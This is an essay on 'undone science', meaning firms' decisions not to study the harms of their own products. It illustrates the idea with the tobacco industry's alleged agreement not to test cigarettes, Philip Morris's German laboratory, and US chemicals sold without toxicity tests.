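# Undone science: why firms choose not to study the harms of their own products

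## What undone science is, and how it differs from hiding results

Undone science is research that nobody has funded, finished or taken up, although civil society groups or others think it is worth doing. Sociologists of science usually use the term for gaps in whole fields, such as missing research on the health of people who live beside refineries. It also applies more narrowly when a firm decides not to run a study that would show whether its product does harm, even though the firm knows what went into the product, keeps the complaint files and often employs people who could test it.

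Choosing not to study a harm differs from suppression, which means hiding, altering or destroying a result that already exists. A court or journalist can in principle uncover a hidden result, but has nothing to uncover if the firm never did the study. People easily confuse the two because either way the public lacks the information.

Most of the studies at issue are cohort studies, animal tests or randomised trials. A cohort study follows a defined group, such as the workers at one plant, and compares its rate of illness or death with the expected rate. An animal test exposes laboratory animals to known doses of a substance and looks for injury or disease that might also occur in people. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to receive a treatment or go without it, so that a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment.

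### Who decides what stays unstudied

The idea of undone science arose from an argument about what sociologists of science should study. *Science Studies and Activism* (Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2002) used the term for socially relevant research that scientists neglect, often because no group has both the money and the interest to pursue it. Its examples included chemical processes that replace hazardous solvents with harmless ones, and trials of whether diet helps to control tumours. In *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, a summary of his own work, Hess lists the 2002 article as the first discussion of the concept.

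Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, including Hess, defined undone science more fully in *Undone Science* (2010) as areas of research that go unfunded, unfinished or ignored, and that social movements or civil society organisations often single out as deserving more work. This definition requires both a gap in research and somebody who notices it. Hess makes the second requirement explicit in *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (2022), where he says that undone science appears when people mobilise in the public interest, look for research that could support their concerns and find little or none.

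Frickel and colleagues think the gaps in research follow a pattern, which they trace to the relations between governments, industries and social movements. Elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and scientists can seldom pursue a question without those funders because research is expensive and depends on complex equipment. Knowledge therefore tends to grow where privileged groups have interests, and a movement that wants to confront an industry finds that the evidence it needs does not exist. They take this argument from Hess's 2007 book and stress that it describes only a tendency, since elites disagree with one another, scientists keep some independence, and some projects cost very little. Even so, a completed study may carry a stigma that damages the researchers' standing.

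In a later book, Hess called undone science "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality". In *Science as Social Struggle*, a review of that book, Raza objects that Hess treats capitalism as mere background. The objection is somewhat relevant to firms, because they find unprofitable research unattractive long before anyone thinks of hiding results.

Gwen Ottinger's case study, one of four in the 2010 paper, shows how the state, an industry and a movement all shaped the same gap in research. People living next to refineries and chemical plants suspected that emissions were making them ill, but little research existed that could tell them whether they were right. Activists gave them a cheap sampling device called a bucket, which collects air over a few minutes, for instance while a plant is flaring or has had an accident. Regulators who want a broad picture of air quality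 sample for twenty-four hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's limits apply to eight-hour or annual averages. Campaigners announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy in 2001 held 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Officials rejected such comparisons, arguing that a few minutes of air can't be used to determine an average. They had a point about the arithmetic, but using averages as the standard also meant disregarding peaks, without any debate, when residents wanted those peaks studied.

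Frickel and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement with terms borrowed from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Nonknowledge is a known gap that people think worth filling. Negative knowledge is a known gap that they think dangerous to fill, or not worth the trouble. Nescience is a gap that nobody is aware of until a surprise reveals it. A movement and an elite can agree that a gap exists but disagree about what filling it would be worth, and to whom, so the same gap can be nonknowledge to the movement and negative knowledge to the elite. For example, a study of pollution peaks might help a refinery's neighbour explain an illness, but at best it would confirm what the refinery already claims.

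The labels do not always divide along those lines. Sahra Gibbon interviewed more than forty-five people at a British breast cancer charity and found very few who wanted to influence its research priorities. Environmental causes were undone science to a marginal group of campaigners and negative knowledge to most of the others. Movements can also stop research. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed forty-one researchers at prestigious American universities in depth, and some of them had given up lines of work for fear of activists. One worked only with mice and fruit flies so that animal rights groups would leave him alone. In *The unknown in process*, Gross (2007) stresses that the types of unknown also change over time. A single report of an injury may be enough to turn nescience into something people can decide to study or leave alone.

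### Agnotology and strategic ignorance

Historians approached the same subject through agnotology, the study of how ignorance is produced and maintained. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) includes in this field knowledge that "could have been but wasn't". Robert Proctor's opening chapter separates three kinds of ignorance. The first, ignorance as a native state, is what people do not know yet, and scientists value it as a prompt to further work. The second, ignorance as selective choice, arises because anyone who looks at one thing neglects another. The third, ignorance as a strategic ploy, is deliberately created and maintained through trade secrets, military classification or, in Proctor's main example, the tobacco industry's long campaign to keep the harms of smoking in doubt.

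Proctor illustrates selective choice with an example from Londa Schiebinger's work. European colonisers brought home the potato, and quinine for malaria, but not the plants that women in the colonies used to prevent or end pregnancies. European governments wanted larger populations and had no use for such plants. Proctor thinks it possible that nobody decided to ignore the plants, and he concedes that the line between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is not always clear.

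A firm's decision not to test falls on the boundary between ordinary selection and strategy. Every firm has to choose what to study, so any single omission looks ordinary, even if the motive is strategic. Proctor also remarks that things once unknown can stay unknown without further effort, which is a practical advantage for a firm. If it never does a study, it avoids the years of press releases and friendly experts needed to cast doubt on a published finding.

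Strategic ignorance means not finding something out because not knowing it is useful. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, the sociologist Linsey McGoey (2012) treats ignorance as an asset that helps people and institutions to command resources, deny liability after a crisis and claim expertise when outcomes are unpredictable. Her case is the American licensing of Ketek, a Sanofi-Aventis antibiotic linked to liver failure. She describes physicians, regulators and manufacturers as often fighting over who could attest to knowing the least about a drug's safety and efficacy. Strategic ignorance is one possible source of what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls preventable uncertainty, meaning whatever is unknown only because nobody ran the available tests.

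### From a question nobody asked to a record somebody destroyed

These concepts were not designed to distinguish studies that were never done from results that were hidden. The related notion of "strategic unknowns", from McGoey's *Strategic unknowns* (2014), covers knowledge that people deflect or conceal as well as knowledge they never had. In *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, Alvesson (2022) applies "wilful ignorance" to organisations that fail to act on knowledge they could readily use. In *Undone Science and Social Movements*, Hess (2022) places undone science at the level of a research field rather than a single company's decisions. Judging a firm's conduct requires finer distinctions, and a scale of six steps covers most cases.

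1. No study proposed. The evidence is silence: research plans, budgets and minutes that never mention the question. Silence is weak evidence, because it fits honest nescience as well as a tacit rule against asking. Testimony can help to tell them apart. Kempner's researchers knew exactly which topics were off limits in their fields, though no written rule existed, because they had seen what happened to colleagues. Employees could learn the same lesson from a manager.

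2. Study proposed and refused. Here a proposal exists, or a budget request, together with an answer. The reasons in the answer matter a great deal, since a refusal may rest on cost, on ethics or on a better study already under way.

3. Study designed so that it is unlikely to find harm. The evidence is the protocol itself, read by somebody who knows what a sound design would need. Size alone can do the work. If a drug injures one user in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no case at all (0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times), and it takes roughly 3,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. A firm can also pay for good research on something else, as the tobacco industry did, in the account of Fernández Pinto, in *To Know or Better Not to*, with grants for work on heredity, infection and nutrition. Design by itself does not prove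 intent. Shell Chemical began an extensive air monitoring programme in Norco, Louisiana, after residents there had used buckets to document high concentrations of toxic compounds. The programme tracked long-term averages, so it could not shed light on the effects of short spikes, but it followed the convention that regulators used.

4. Study begun and stopped. Contracts, enrolment lists and the date of the last measurement show that work had started. What needs establishing is who had looked at the data by then, and whether the protocol contained a rule for stopping early.

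5. Result found and withheld. The evidence is a dated report in the firm's files, set beside what the firm gave to regulators, customers or journals in the same period.

6. Record destroyed. Proof has to come from around the hole: a reference in another document, an index entry, a copy in someone else's hands, a witness.

Stopping a study early can be either undone science or suppression. A firm that cancels a trial before anyone has seen the data has left science undone, but if it cancels because the early figures look bad and then withholds them, it is hiding a result, even if an incomplete one. A study designed to miss the harm is also undone science, because it produces no adverse result to hide, though a firm that advertises the finding of no harm as proof of safety is still misleading people.

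The steps describe what exists at each point, and later steps are not always more blameworthy. Withholding a trivial result may be less wrong than refusing to investigate a lethal hazard. The two ends of the scale are also hard for outsiders to tell apart, because they find no records whether a firm destroyed them all or nobody raised the question.

### When an omission deserves blame

Infinitely many studies are undone, and most of the omissions are innocent. This is the main objection to the idea of undone science, and the idea's originators conceded much of it. Woodhouse and colleagues accept that nobody has a formula for the correct balance of research, so nobody can argue conclusively that a given balance is wrong. Proctor grants that almost everything must go unstudied. Gaudet (2014), in *Absence and Presence in Science*, adds that natural scientists do not regard ignorance as a fault,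 because to them it marks the limits of what they know and drives further research.

Some gaps in knowledge even deserve protection. In *Don't mind the knowledge gap*, Gross points to the right not to know in medicine, which protects people from unwanted information about themselves. The Nuremberg Code strictly limits experiments on human beings, and in 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar called for a moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering. Other gaps cannot be closed. In the dispute over chlorinated chemicals, critics of regulating each substance separately argued that there were too many compounds to test one at a time. Frickel and colleagues call such research "undoable science".

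Woodhouse and colleagues reply that some patterns are stark, and that every scholar picks topics on contestable grounds. This is a fair defence of campaigning scholarship, but it is too weak a basis for accusing a particular firm, because a lopsided body of research does not show that any one company did wrong. An accusation against a firm can avoid the problem of balance, however, because it concerns one study, and we don't have to rank that study against every other to ask whether it should have gone ahead. Most of the answer depends on five tests.

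A gap in research counts as undone science only if the firm had a warning sign, such as a cluster of complaints, an odd result in animals or a known hazard in a closely related chemical. Without one, the gap is nescience, and nobody can fairly blame the firm for not asking a question it had no reason to ask.

A feasible method must have existed at the time. This excludes undoable science, and it excludes studies that no ethics committee would allow.

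The study's cost must have been small compared with what was at stake. As a rough guide, a study is worth its cost *C* when *C* < *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the suspected harm is real, *d* is the chance that the study would detect it if so, and *L* is the loss that the firm could then prevent. Firms and the public can disagree about this calculation in good faith, but each side also has a reason to skew it, because the firm pays *C* while other people bear most of *L*.

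The firm must have had access to something outsiders lacked, such as the formula, medical records or data on users. If a university could have done the same work, the firm is not the only one responsible for the omission. The bucket campaigns show that outsiders can sometimes collect evidence with very few resources, but a bucket only measures what has already left the plant.

The last test is whether there is a traceable decision showing that somebody considered the study and turned it down. This separates strategic ignorance from drift, and it is the hardest test to establish. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* argues that the usual social science approaches are not ideal for studying deliberate ignorance inside an organisation, and looks for it through material objects. For an outside investigator the nearest equivalent is paperwork, which can mislead, because firms that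 discuss risks openly in writing leave a trail that firms whose staff have learned to say nothing do not. A missing paper trail should therefore count against a finding of intent, but it does not excuse a firm that meets the other four tests, which may still have been negligent.

A hypothetical company sells a waterproofing spray for shoes to two million people a year. In one winter, its helpline logs thirty calls from customers who became short of breath after using the spray in a closed room. The company's toxicologist proposes following up with the callers and running an inhalation test in rats at the concentrations expected in a small bathroom, at a total cost of £200,000. In an email, her manager declines because the company would have to report a bad result to the regulator.

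The calls are only a modest warning sign, because breathlessness in winter has many causes. Inhalation tests in rats are an established method. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the spray injures one buyer in 10,000. If it does, there would be 200 injuries a year, and at £50,000 each the preventable loss would be £10 million. If the test would detect a real hazard seven times in ten, its expected value for a single year's sales is 0.1 × 0.7 × £10 million, or £700,000, and it costs £200,000. Any laboratory could buy the spray and expose rats to it, but only the company knows about the thirty callers and can telephone them. The email shows the company's decision and, unusually, its motive.

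So the omission is blameworthy, and it counts on the scale as a study proposed and refused. The company has not suppressed a test result, because none exists. The helpline log does exist, so if the regulator asks for complaints and the manager leaves out those thirty calls, he is hiding evidence. The company has also never checked whether the spray damages hearing, but it is not at fault for that, because nobody has complained of hearing damage and nothing in the formula suggests it.

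## Tobacco companies and the agreement not to test their own cigarettes

A company that decides not to test its own product cannot stop a rival from testing it and publishing the result. American cigarette makers allegedly removed that risk by agreeing that none of them would run such tests. *Gentleman's Agreement*, an entry in the online encyclopedia SourceWatch, whose tobacco pages were funded by an anti-smoking foundation, describes an informal pact between the largest American manufacturers and British American Tobacco. Under the pact, the firms would not do biological tests on cigarettes in their own laboratories or compete over whose cigarettes were least dangerous. These tests expose animals or living cells to smoke or tar to see what damage follows. According to the government lawyers who later sued the industry, the pact served partly to spare the companies from answering public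 questions about the diseases that smoking causes.

### What people in the industry said about the pact

The pact was informal, so the evidence for it is mostly remarks in internal papers. The companies had to release millions of pages of these papers under a 1998 legal settlement. In an early reference to the pact, in November 1968, Helmut Wakeham, the director of research at Philip Morris, wrote to the company's head of operations to argue that it needed its own biological data. He said he had reason to believe that some large competitors were expanding such studies in their own facilities "in spite of previous arrangements within the tobacco industry". He added that American Tobacco had moved its biomedical work that summer from the Medical College of Virginia to a company site in extreme secrecy.

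According to SourceWatch, British American Tobacco left the agreement in 1976 so that it could market low-tar cigarettes more freely. In 1981 Frank Colby of R.J. Reynolds reported that Philip Morris was not living up to the "alleged 'gentlemen's agreement'", because it had been running animal laboratories on its American premises for at least three or four years. William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, testified in 2002 that colleagues and superiors had told him about an agreement among the manufacturers.

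Some such understanding probably existed. Farone was repeating what others had told him, and Colby hedged with the word "alleged". But these men worked for competing firms and spoke decades apart, and Colby had little reason to invent a rule and then claim in an internal memo that a competitor had broken it.

The terms of the agreement are less certain. Colby described a ban on animal laboratories on company premises in the United States. Farone described a ban on internal biological research into cigarettes as sold, which would have left a firm free to test prototypes. Cancer Research UK's *Big tobacco firms guilty of racketeering rules US court* (2006) reported an agreement not to harm each other's brands. A firm could therefore keep one version of the agreement while breaking another, for instance by testing its ordinary cigarettes on rats in Germany.

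### What Judge Kessler found

The federal government sued the manufacturers in 1999 under racketeering law. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) held that they had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government alleged. In a concluding finding, reprinted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), she wrote that the defendants "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research". Her wording covers both undone science and suppression. She attributed this and other conduct to different companies at different times over about fifty years, and wrote that they acted to maintain their public positions on smoking, protect themselves in litigation and avoid regulation.

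The companies had denied fraud and conspiracy, and Kessler did not accept all of the government's claims. She found that it had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. This finding bears on the second half of the alleged pact, since firms that had promised not to compete on safety would be expected to hold back safer cigarettes. An appeals court upheld part of her decision and vacated part of it in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2010, according to the US Surgeon General's *Appendix 14.2*.

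### Why avoiding research took an agreement

Cigarettes are similar, so a study showing that one brand's smoke causes tumours in mice is also evidence against the other brands. The manufacturers as a group were therefore better off if nobody tested. But each firm had a reason to test alone, because its own data could help it prepare for lawsuits before its competitors did, or design a cigarette that it could sell as safer. Price-fixing cartels face the same problem, since every member gains from the high price but is tempted to undercut it.

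Firms in such a pact need to watch each other, because secret testing pays more the longer rivals take to notice it. As an invented example, suppose a firm gains *g* a year by testing secretly until its rivals notice. After that they all test, and every firm loses *h* a year to lawsuits, warnings and regulation. Suppose the firm values money a year from now at 0.9 of its value today. If the rivals notice after one year, the later losses are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times *h*, so breaking the pact pays only if *g* is more than nine times *h*. If they take four years, it pays if *g* is more than about 1.9 times *h*. Colby's memo is an instance of such watching. He reported a breach that was already three or four years old and noted that the information had gone to "all concerned".

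An agreement not to test also makes a manufacturer's silence less informative. Without the agreement, a manufacturer that believed its brand was relatively safe would want to test it and advertise the result, so smokers could reasonably become suspicious of brands whose makers stayed silent. If all the manufacturers agree to stay silent, smokers learn nothing from their silence. Outsiders may even assume that each firm independently judged the research not worth doing, when the firms decided together.

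The pact did not stop firms from experimenting. According to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, tobacco companies have done animal research since at least the 1960s, when they tried to find and remove the chemicals that caused cancer. British American Tobacco painted mouse skin with test material and ran inhalation studies on animals.

R.J. Reynolds also had an animal laboratory, which it closed in 1970. On the six-step scale this counts as work begun and stopped. The date alone doesn't show that Reynolds was obeying the pact, because companies also close laboratories to save money. But it gives some context for Colby's complaint, since Reynolds had learned, eleven years after closing its own laboratory, that its competitor was running one.

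### Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne

Philip Morris had found another way to do the research before it set up animal laboratories in the United States. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth?* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) traces the arrangement through the company's internal documents.

In 1969 Wakeham proposed that Philip Morris set up an in-house laboratory to expose several animal species to smoke and test for cancer. He argued that the company had to know more about its products than anyone else, so that neither competitors nor critics could surprise it. Joseph Cullman, the chairman and chief executive, had serious reservations. In February 1970 he instead accepted a plan for contract research in Europe, which he called "relatively lacking in risk and unattractive repercussions in this country". That year INBIFO, a German research institute, came up for sale. Wakeham recommended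 buying it as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country", and Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary.

The company then kept its distance. Philip Morris decided which studies to authorise, but Ragnar Rylander, a professor at a Swedish university, acted as coordinator and passed summaries of the reports to the United States. Cigarette samples went to the Swiss subsidiary, which sent them on to Cologne. When a researcher suggested in 1977 that he might post samples directly, a senior executive reprimanded him and raised the possibility of a dummy mailing address. A handwritten note, which lawyers in a later case attributed to Rylander's contact at Philip Morris, Thomas Osdene, asked for important letters to go to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. (Kessler's court penalised Philip Morris in 2004 for destroying evidence, according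 to a case chronology from the US Department of Justice.)

INBIFO studied sidestream smoke, which rises from the burning tip of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke that bystanders breathe. In 1982 its scientists reported on rats that had breathed either sidestream smoke or mainstream smoke, the kind a smoker draws through the cigarette, for 21 days. It took two to four times as much mainstream smoke to produce the same effects on measures such as body weight and breathing rate. Diethelm and colleagues traced more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989. They found no paper on the subject published by INBIFO's researchers before 1994, and no sign that the findings on its dangers were published later.

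This was now suppression rather than undone science, but it served the same purpose as not testing because it let the industry keep claiming ignorance. In a 1980 memo, William Dunn, a senior Philip Morris scientist, described the industry's position in lawsuits: "Within our laboratories no work is being conducted on biological systems." A lawyer could defend that sentence by arguing that "our laboratories" did not include a German institute bought by a Swiss subsidiary and coordinated by a Swedish professor. But if Colby was right about the animal laboratories in the United States, the statement was already false there.

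Moving research abroad therefore let Philip Morris learn what its products did and prepare its defence while keeping most of the benefits of ignorance. American courts, regulators and most of the company's own employees did not know that there was anything to ask for. But in 1990 the law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon advised the company that INBIFO's documents were not immune from disclosure in American lawsuits. Three years later the company's lawyers seemed somewhat comforted that most of the institute's records were on computers and in German.

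Two of the paper's three authors were not neutral: they were anti-smoking campaigners whom Rylander had sued for libel over their statements about him. A Geneva court found those statements true in 2003. Philip Morris also became more open about INBIFO. In 1997 one of its executives pressed colleagues to submit particular studies of second-hand smoke to scientific journals. Executives later testified about the laboratory under oath and called it the world's leading centre for inhalation studies.

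### How lawyers chose what to fund

The manufacturers also paid for research together. In 1954 their chief executives and John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to create doubt.

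The council's scientific advisory board reviewed ordinary grant applications, but lawyers had a separate route for research projects. Kessler devoted part of her opinion to joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed, including the council's "special projects", the lawyers' special accounts and the development of expert witnesses. Before the trial, the US Department of Justice alleged in its *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) that lawyers recommended which research projects to approve.

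When reviewing a research proposal, a scientist considers whether the method can answer the question, while a lawyer defending the company considers how an opponent could use the answer. If the lawyer advises against the study at this stage, the company has no adverse result to disclose, and it may be able to keep even the reason for the refusal confidential as legal advice. Screening by lawyers is therefore an efficient way to leave science undone. Lawyers' review of research at Meta raises similar questions.

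Lawyers also had influence inside the companies. Kluger, in *The writings of Richard Kluger*, describes clashes between Wakeham and Paul Smith, the Philip Morris house counsel whom the company had put in charge of smoking and health. In 1988 Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco described a Philip Morris plan to recruit scientists to work on environmental tobacco smoke. Philip Morris scientists would set the general direction of the research, and lawyers would then filter out sensitive areas. She called the involvement of outside lawyers at such a basic scientific level questionable.

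In a December 1970 memo on the best programme for the research council, Wakeham admitted that the industry wanted "evidence which we believe denies the allegation that cigaret smoking causes disease". He thought such evidence would be difficult, if not impossible, to find, and he considered three alternatives. The industry could look for other causes of the diseases linked to smoking, to get itself "off the hook", but he saw little prospect of success. It could cultivate scientists as expert witnesses, though their links to the industry might soon taint them. He preferred the third option, research that would give the industry information it could use directly.

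A study of inherited susceptibility to lung cancer may be sound, but if it doesn't compare smokers with non-smokers, it cannot show how much of the disease smoking causes. Enough grants of this kind, like the ones for heredity, infection and nutrition, give an industry a long list of publications on lung cancer and several alternative explanations to offer a jury. They also fit the tobacco industry's "holding strategy", which Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at its Tobacco Institute, described in a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch. That strategy included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

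In 1980 Robert Seligman, the vice president for research and development at Philip Morris, circulated a list of possible long-term studies, including some on the positive effects of smoking. He also circulated a list of three subjects he felt the company should avoid, including new tests for carcinogenicity and any "attempt to relate human disease to smoking". The second list is unusually clear evidence of a decision not to know, because it ruled out whole subjects before anyone had proposed a particular study. Four years later the company closed its nicotine laboratory.

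### The companies' defence

The manufacturers answered that outside scientists were already doing the research, and that people would find those scientists more credible than a cigarette company. There is some truth in this. Surgeons had published on the link between smoking and lung cancer as early as 1939, a leading medical journal published a landmark article on it in 1950, and the US Surgeon General's 1964 report described the dangers of smoking. Scientists did not need Philip Morris's help to establish that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and many people would have distrusted a reassuring study from the company.

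But the firms did not treat the outside scientists as credible. Kessler found that the firms had publicly denied and played down the dangers of smoking for decades while recognising them internally. The industry also did not publish its list of 599 cigarette ingredients until 1994, so an independent toxicologist testing a cigarette before then could not know everything that had gone into it. Wakeham did not think outside research was enough for Philip Morris either, and complained in 1968 that its findings often reached the company only after publication.

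The defence also fails to explain why the firms would need a pact. If outside research made company research redundant, each manufacturer could have decided on its own not to fund any, and it would have had no reason to care whether a competitor wasted money on animal research. Reynolds evidently did care, since Colby treated Philip Morris's animal laboratories as a breach of the pact.

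## Industrial chemicals sold without long-term toxicity tests

The law let American chemical makers sell most of their products without testing them, so they needed no pact like the one alleged among the tobacco companies. In 1984, after a four-year study, the National Research Council (NRC), part of the US National Academy of Sciences, estimated that about 80 per cent of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce had no toxicity information. These were industrial substances, such as solvents and the raw materials of plastics, that needed no approval before sale. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, cites the study as her main evidence that preventable uncertainty is widespread.

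### What the 1984 survey counted

The NRC listed 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough idea of whether a chemical can cause cancer, birth defects, or damage to the nerves or the reproductive system. Few chemicals needed all of them. If people were unlikely to have much contact with a substance, eleven tests could be enough, and one or two were enough for a first screening. The NRC then graded chemicals by how fully the existing tests allowed their health hazards to be assessed, from completely to not at all. The standard for unregulated chemicals was low, since any one of five basic tests counted as "minimal" information.

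Nobody could search the records of every chemical, so the NRC examined a random sample of 100 and extrapolated, according to *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997). The report is by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group that later copied the method. Wagner reprints the estimates for each category.

| Category | Number of chemicals | Complete assessment possible | No toxicity information |
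|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 18% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 3,350 | 10% | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 5% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 2% | 56% |
| Unregulated, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 0% | 78% |
| Unregulated, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 0% | 76% |
| Unregulated, volume unknown | 21,752 | 0% | 82% |

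Drugs and pesticides, which generally need tests and official approval before sale, have been studied most thoroughly. Technical limits can't explain the difference, because a laboratory can feed rats a solvent as easily as a weedkiller. The approval rules may not fully explain it either. Drugs and pesticides are meant to act on living things, so their makers have to study biological effects to develop them at all. Cosmetics needed no approval in the United States, yet 44 per cent of their ingredients had some toxicity information, perhaps because a cream that causes a rash soon brings complaints. Approval rules also did not guarantee thorough testing, since a complete assessment was possible for fewer than one in five drug ingredients.

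Production volumes give stronger evidence that the rules mattered. The NRC found that firms had tested chemicals produced at a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) or more a year no more often, and no more adequately, than the rest. If firms tested voluntarily in proportion to how many people they might harm, or how much money they had at stake, they should have tested the biggest sellers most.

Volume is an imperfect guide to exposure, because factories use up some chemicals in making others. The sample was also small, so a modest effect of volume could easily have gone unnoticed. If the NRC had spread its 100 chemicals evenly over the seven categories, each would have had about fourteen, and a figure like 78 per cent would have a margin of error of more than plus or minus 20 points. But the gap of more than 50 points between drugs and unregulated chemicals is too wide to attribute to chance.

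### Untested, or only unpublished

Later surveys searched only public records, so they could not tell missing tests from unpublished ones. Roe and colleagues sampled 100 chemicals that were made in or imported into the United States in quantities above a million pounds a year and that regulators had already singled out for attention. They looked for the basic screening data that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had agreed on in 1990. At least some of the health data were missing from the public record for 71 per cent of the sample.

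Tests were most often missing for the harms that take longest to appear. More than 90 per cent of the sampled chemicals had been tested for acute toxicity, which usually means finding the dose that kills an animal quickly. But 63 per cent had no cancer test, 53 per cent had no test for effects on reproduction, and more than half had no long-term test at all. Acute poisoning is hard to ignore, but a worker who develops cancer twenty years after exposure may never connect it with a particular chemical. Wagner argues that courts reward firms for not studying such harms by demanding proof of that connection.

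EDF asked Dow and DuPont to check its scores for 17 of their chemicals, and the companies agreed with 15. DuPont pointed to a published study that EDF's computer search had missed. Dow said it had private studies of one chemical, and argued that another was so similar to well-tested substances that toxicologists could judge it without new experiments. Both of Dow's points became important when the government asked companies for their data.

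The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did its own count in 1998, covering 2,863 high-volume chemicals. According to EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), 43 per cent had no publicly available basic hazard data, and only 7 per cent had the full OECD set. The chemical manufacturers' trade association reached similar conclusions in a study published two months later. EPA also counted tests on fish and data on how chemicals break down in the environment, so the fall from 78 per cent in 1984 to 43 per cent does not show that testing had improved.

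That year EPA, EDF and two industry associations launched the High Production Volume Challenge, in which companies volunteered to "sponsor" chemicals. A sponsor summarised the data it had, published a plan for filling the gaps and took public comments. Companies had sponsored 2,222 chemicals by July 2004, according to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*. They often worked in consortia, which made sense because testing a chemical benefits every firm that makes it.

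Of the existing studies that sponsors submitted directly to the programme, 59 per cent, or 6,801, had not been public before. Much of the research that seemed not to exist had therefore been done but not published. This was not necessarily suppression. The law already required companies to tell EPA about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they did not have to publish a reassuring rat study, and publishing one gave competitors free data. Keeping an alarming result from regulators, as allegedly happened with PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, is more serious.

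Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the items in the data set. They filled many of the other gaps by inference. In the "category approach", a sponsor groups chemicals of similar structure, tests some and estimates the properties of the rest from the pattern in the results. Such groups covered 81 per cent of the chemicals in sponsors' plans. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, thought sponsors relied too much on inference, and reported that EDF or EPA had raised significant concerns about most of the initial submissions, though revisions appeared to resolve many of them.

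Animal welfare was also a reason to run as few new tests as possible. Two animal welfare groups commented on 62 per cent of the test plans and often argued against testing. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*, also note that the programme could involve extensive animal testing. A well-founded inference from a similar chemical may be nearly as informative as a new experiment and spares the animals, but the company making the inference would also prefer a reassuring answer.

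Denison, who worked for EDF, which had helped to launch the Challenge, gave industry a D and EPA a C minus. By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, 40 per cent of the 2,782 chemicals on the original list had final data sets. Another 20 per cent had only initial submissions, 15 per cent had neither, 15 per cent were exempt or off the list, and the remaining 10 per cent had no sponsor. EPA could in principle force companies to test the unsponsored chemicals, but it had issued test rules for 16 of the 265 that Denison counted.

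### Why EPA needed evidence before it could ask for evidence

Congress declared in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 that companies that make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing adequate data on them. Section 4 allowed EPA to require tests, but only after the agency had made several formal findings about the chemical.

To require testing, EPA first had to find either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and that substantial amounts might reach the environment or many people might be exposed. It then had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. Roe and colleagues call this a Catch-22 because the agency needed data to show that it needed data, for each chemical and even for each test.

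The exposure route did not depend on evidence of harm, but Roe and colleagues note that hardly anyone monitors chemicals whose hazards are unknown, so evidence of exposure was often missing too. Manufacturers also sued to delay testing requirements, and two appeals courts remarked that EPA had to justify its actions under this act more fully than federal agencies usually do.

In twenty years EPA took testing actions of all kinds on 263 chemicals. It had required testing under section 4 for only five of the 71 chemicals in EDF's sample that lacked screening data. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2005 that the act generally left the costly and slow work of obtaining data to EPA.

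The rules for new chemicals were not much stricter. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before it started manufacturing, but it did not have to run any toxicity tests first, and more than half of the notices contained no toxicity data. EPA instead relied on models that compare a new molecule with known ones. In 2006 GAO warned that these models are not always accurate and that they depend on earlier tests of similar molecules.

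Under this arrangement a company could lower its chance of having to test by not testing. The lack of testing also makes it hard to blame individual firms, because a screening test is often what would give the first warning of a slow disease. Most makers of untested chemicals had probably seen nothing alarming, and some may never have considered the possibility of harm. Wagner cites a study of nine companies in which responsibility for product design was so divided that officials could wrongly assume a colleague had checked for hazards. A duty to test works better than blame against this kind of ignorance because it applies whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

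Congress moved partway towards such a duty in 2016. Under the amended act, EPA can order a company to test a chemical when it needs data to set priorities or evaluate risks, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA must also decide on each new chemical before manufacture begins. Previously, a company could proceed if EPA had not acted within the review period. But Congress did not require a minimum set of tests for every chemical, so one that EPA has not selected for testing can still be on sale untested.

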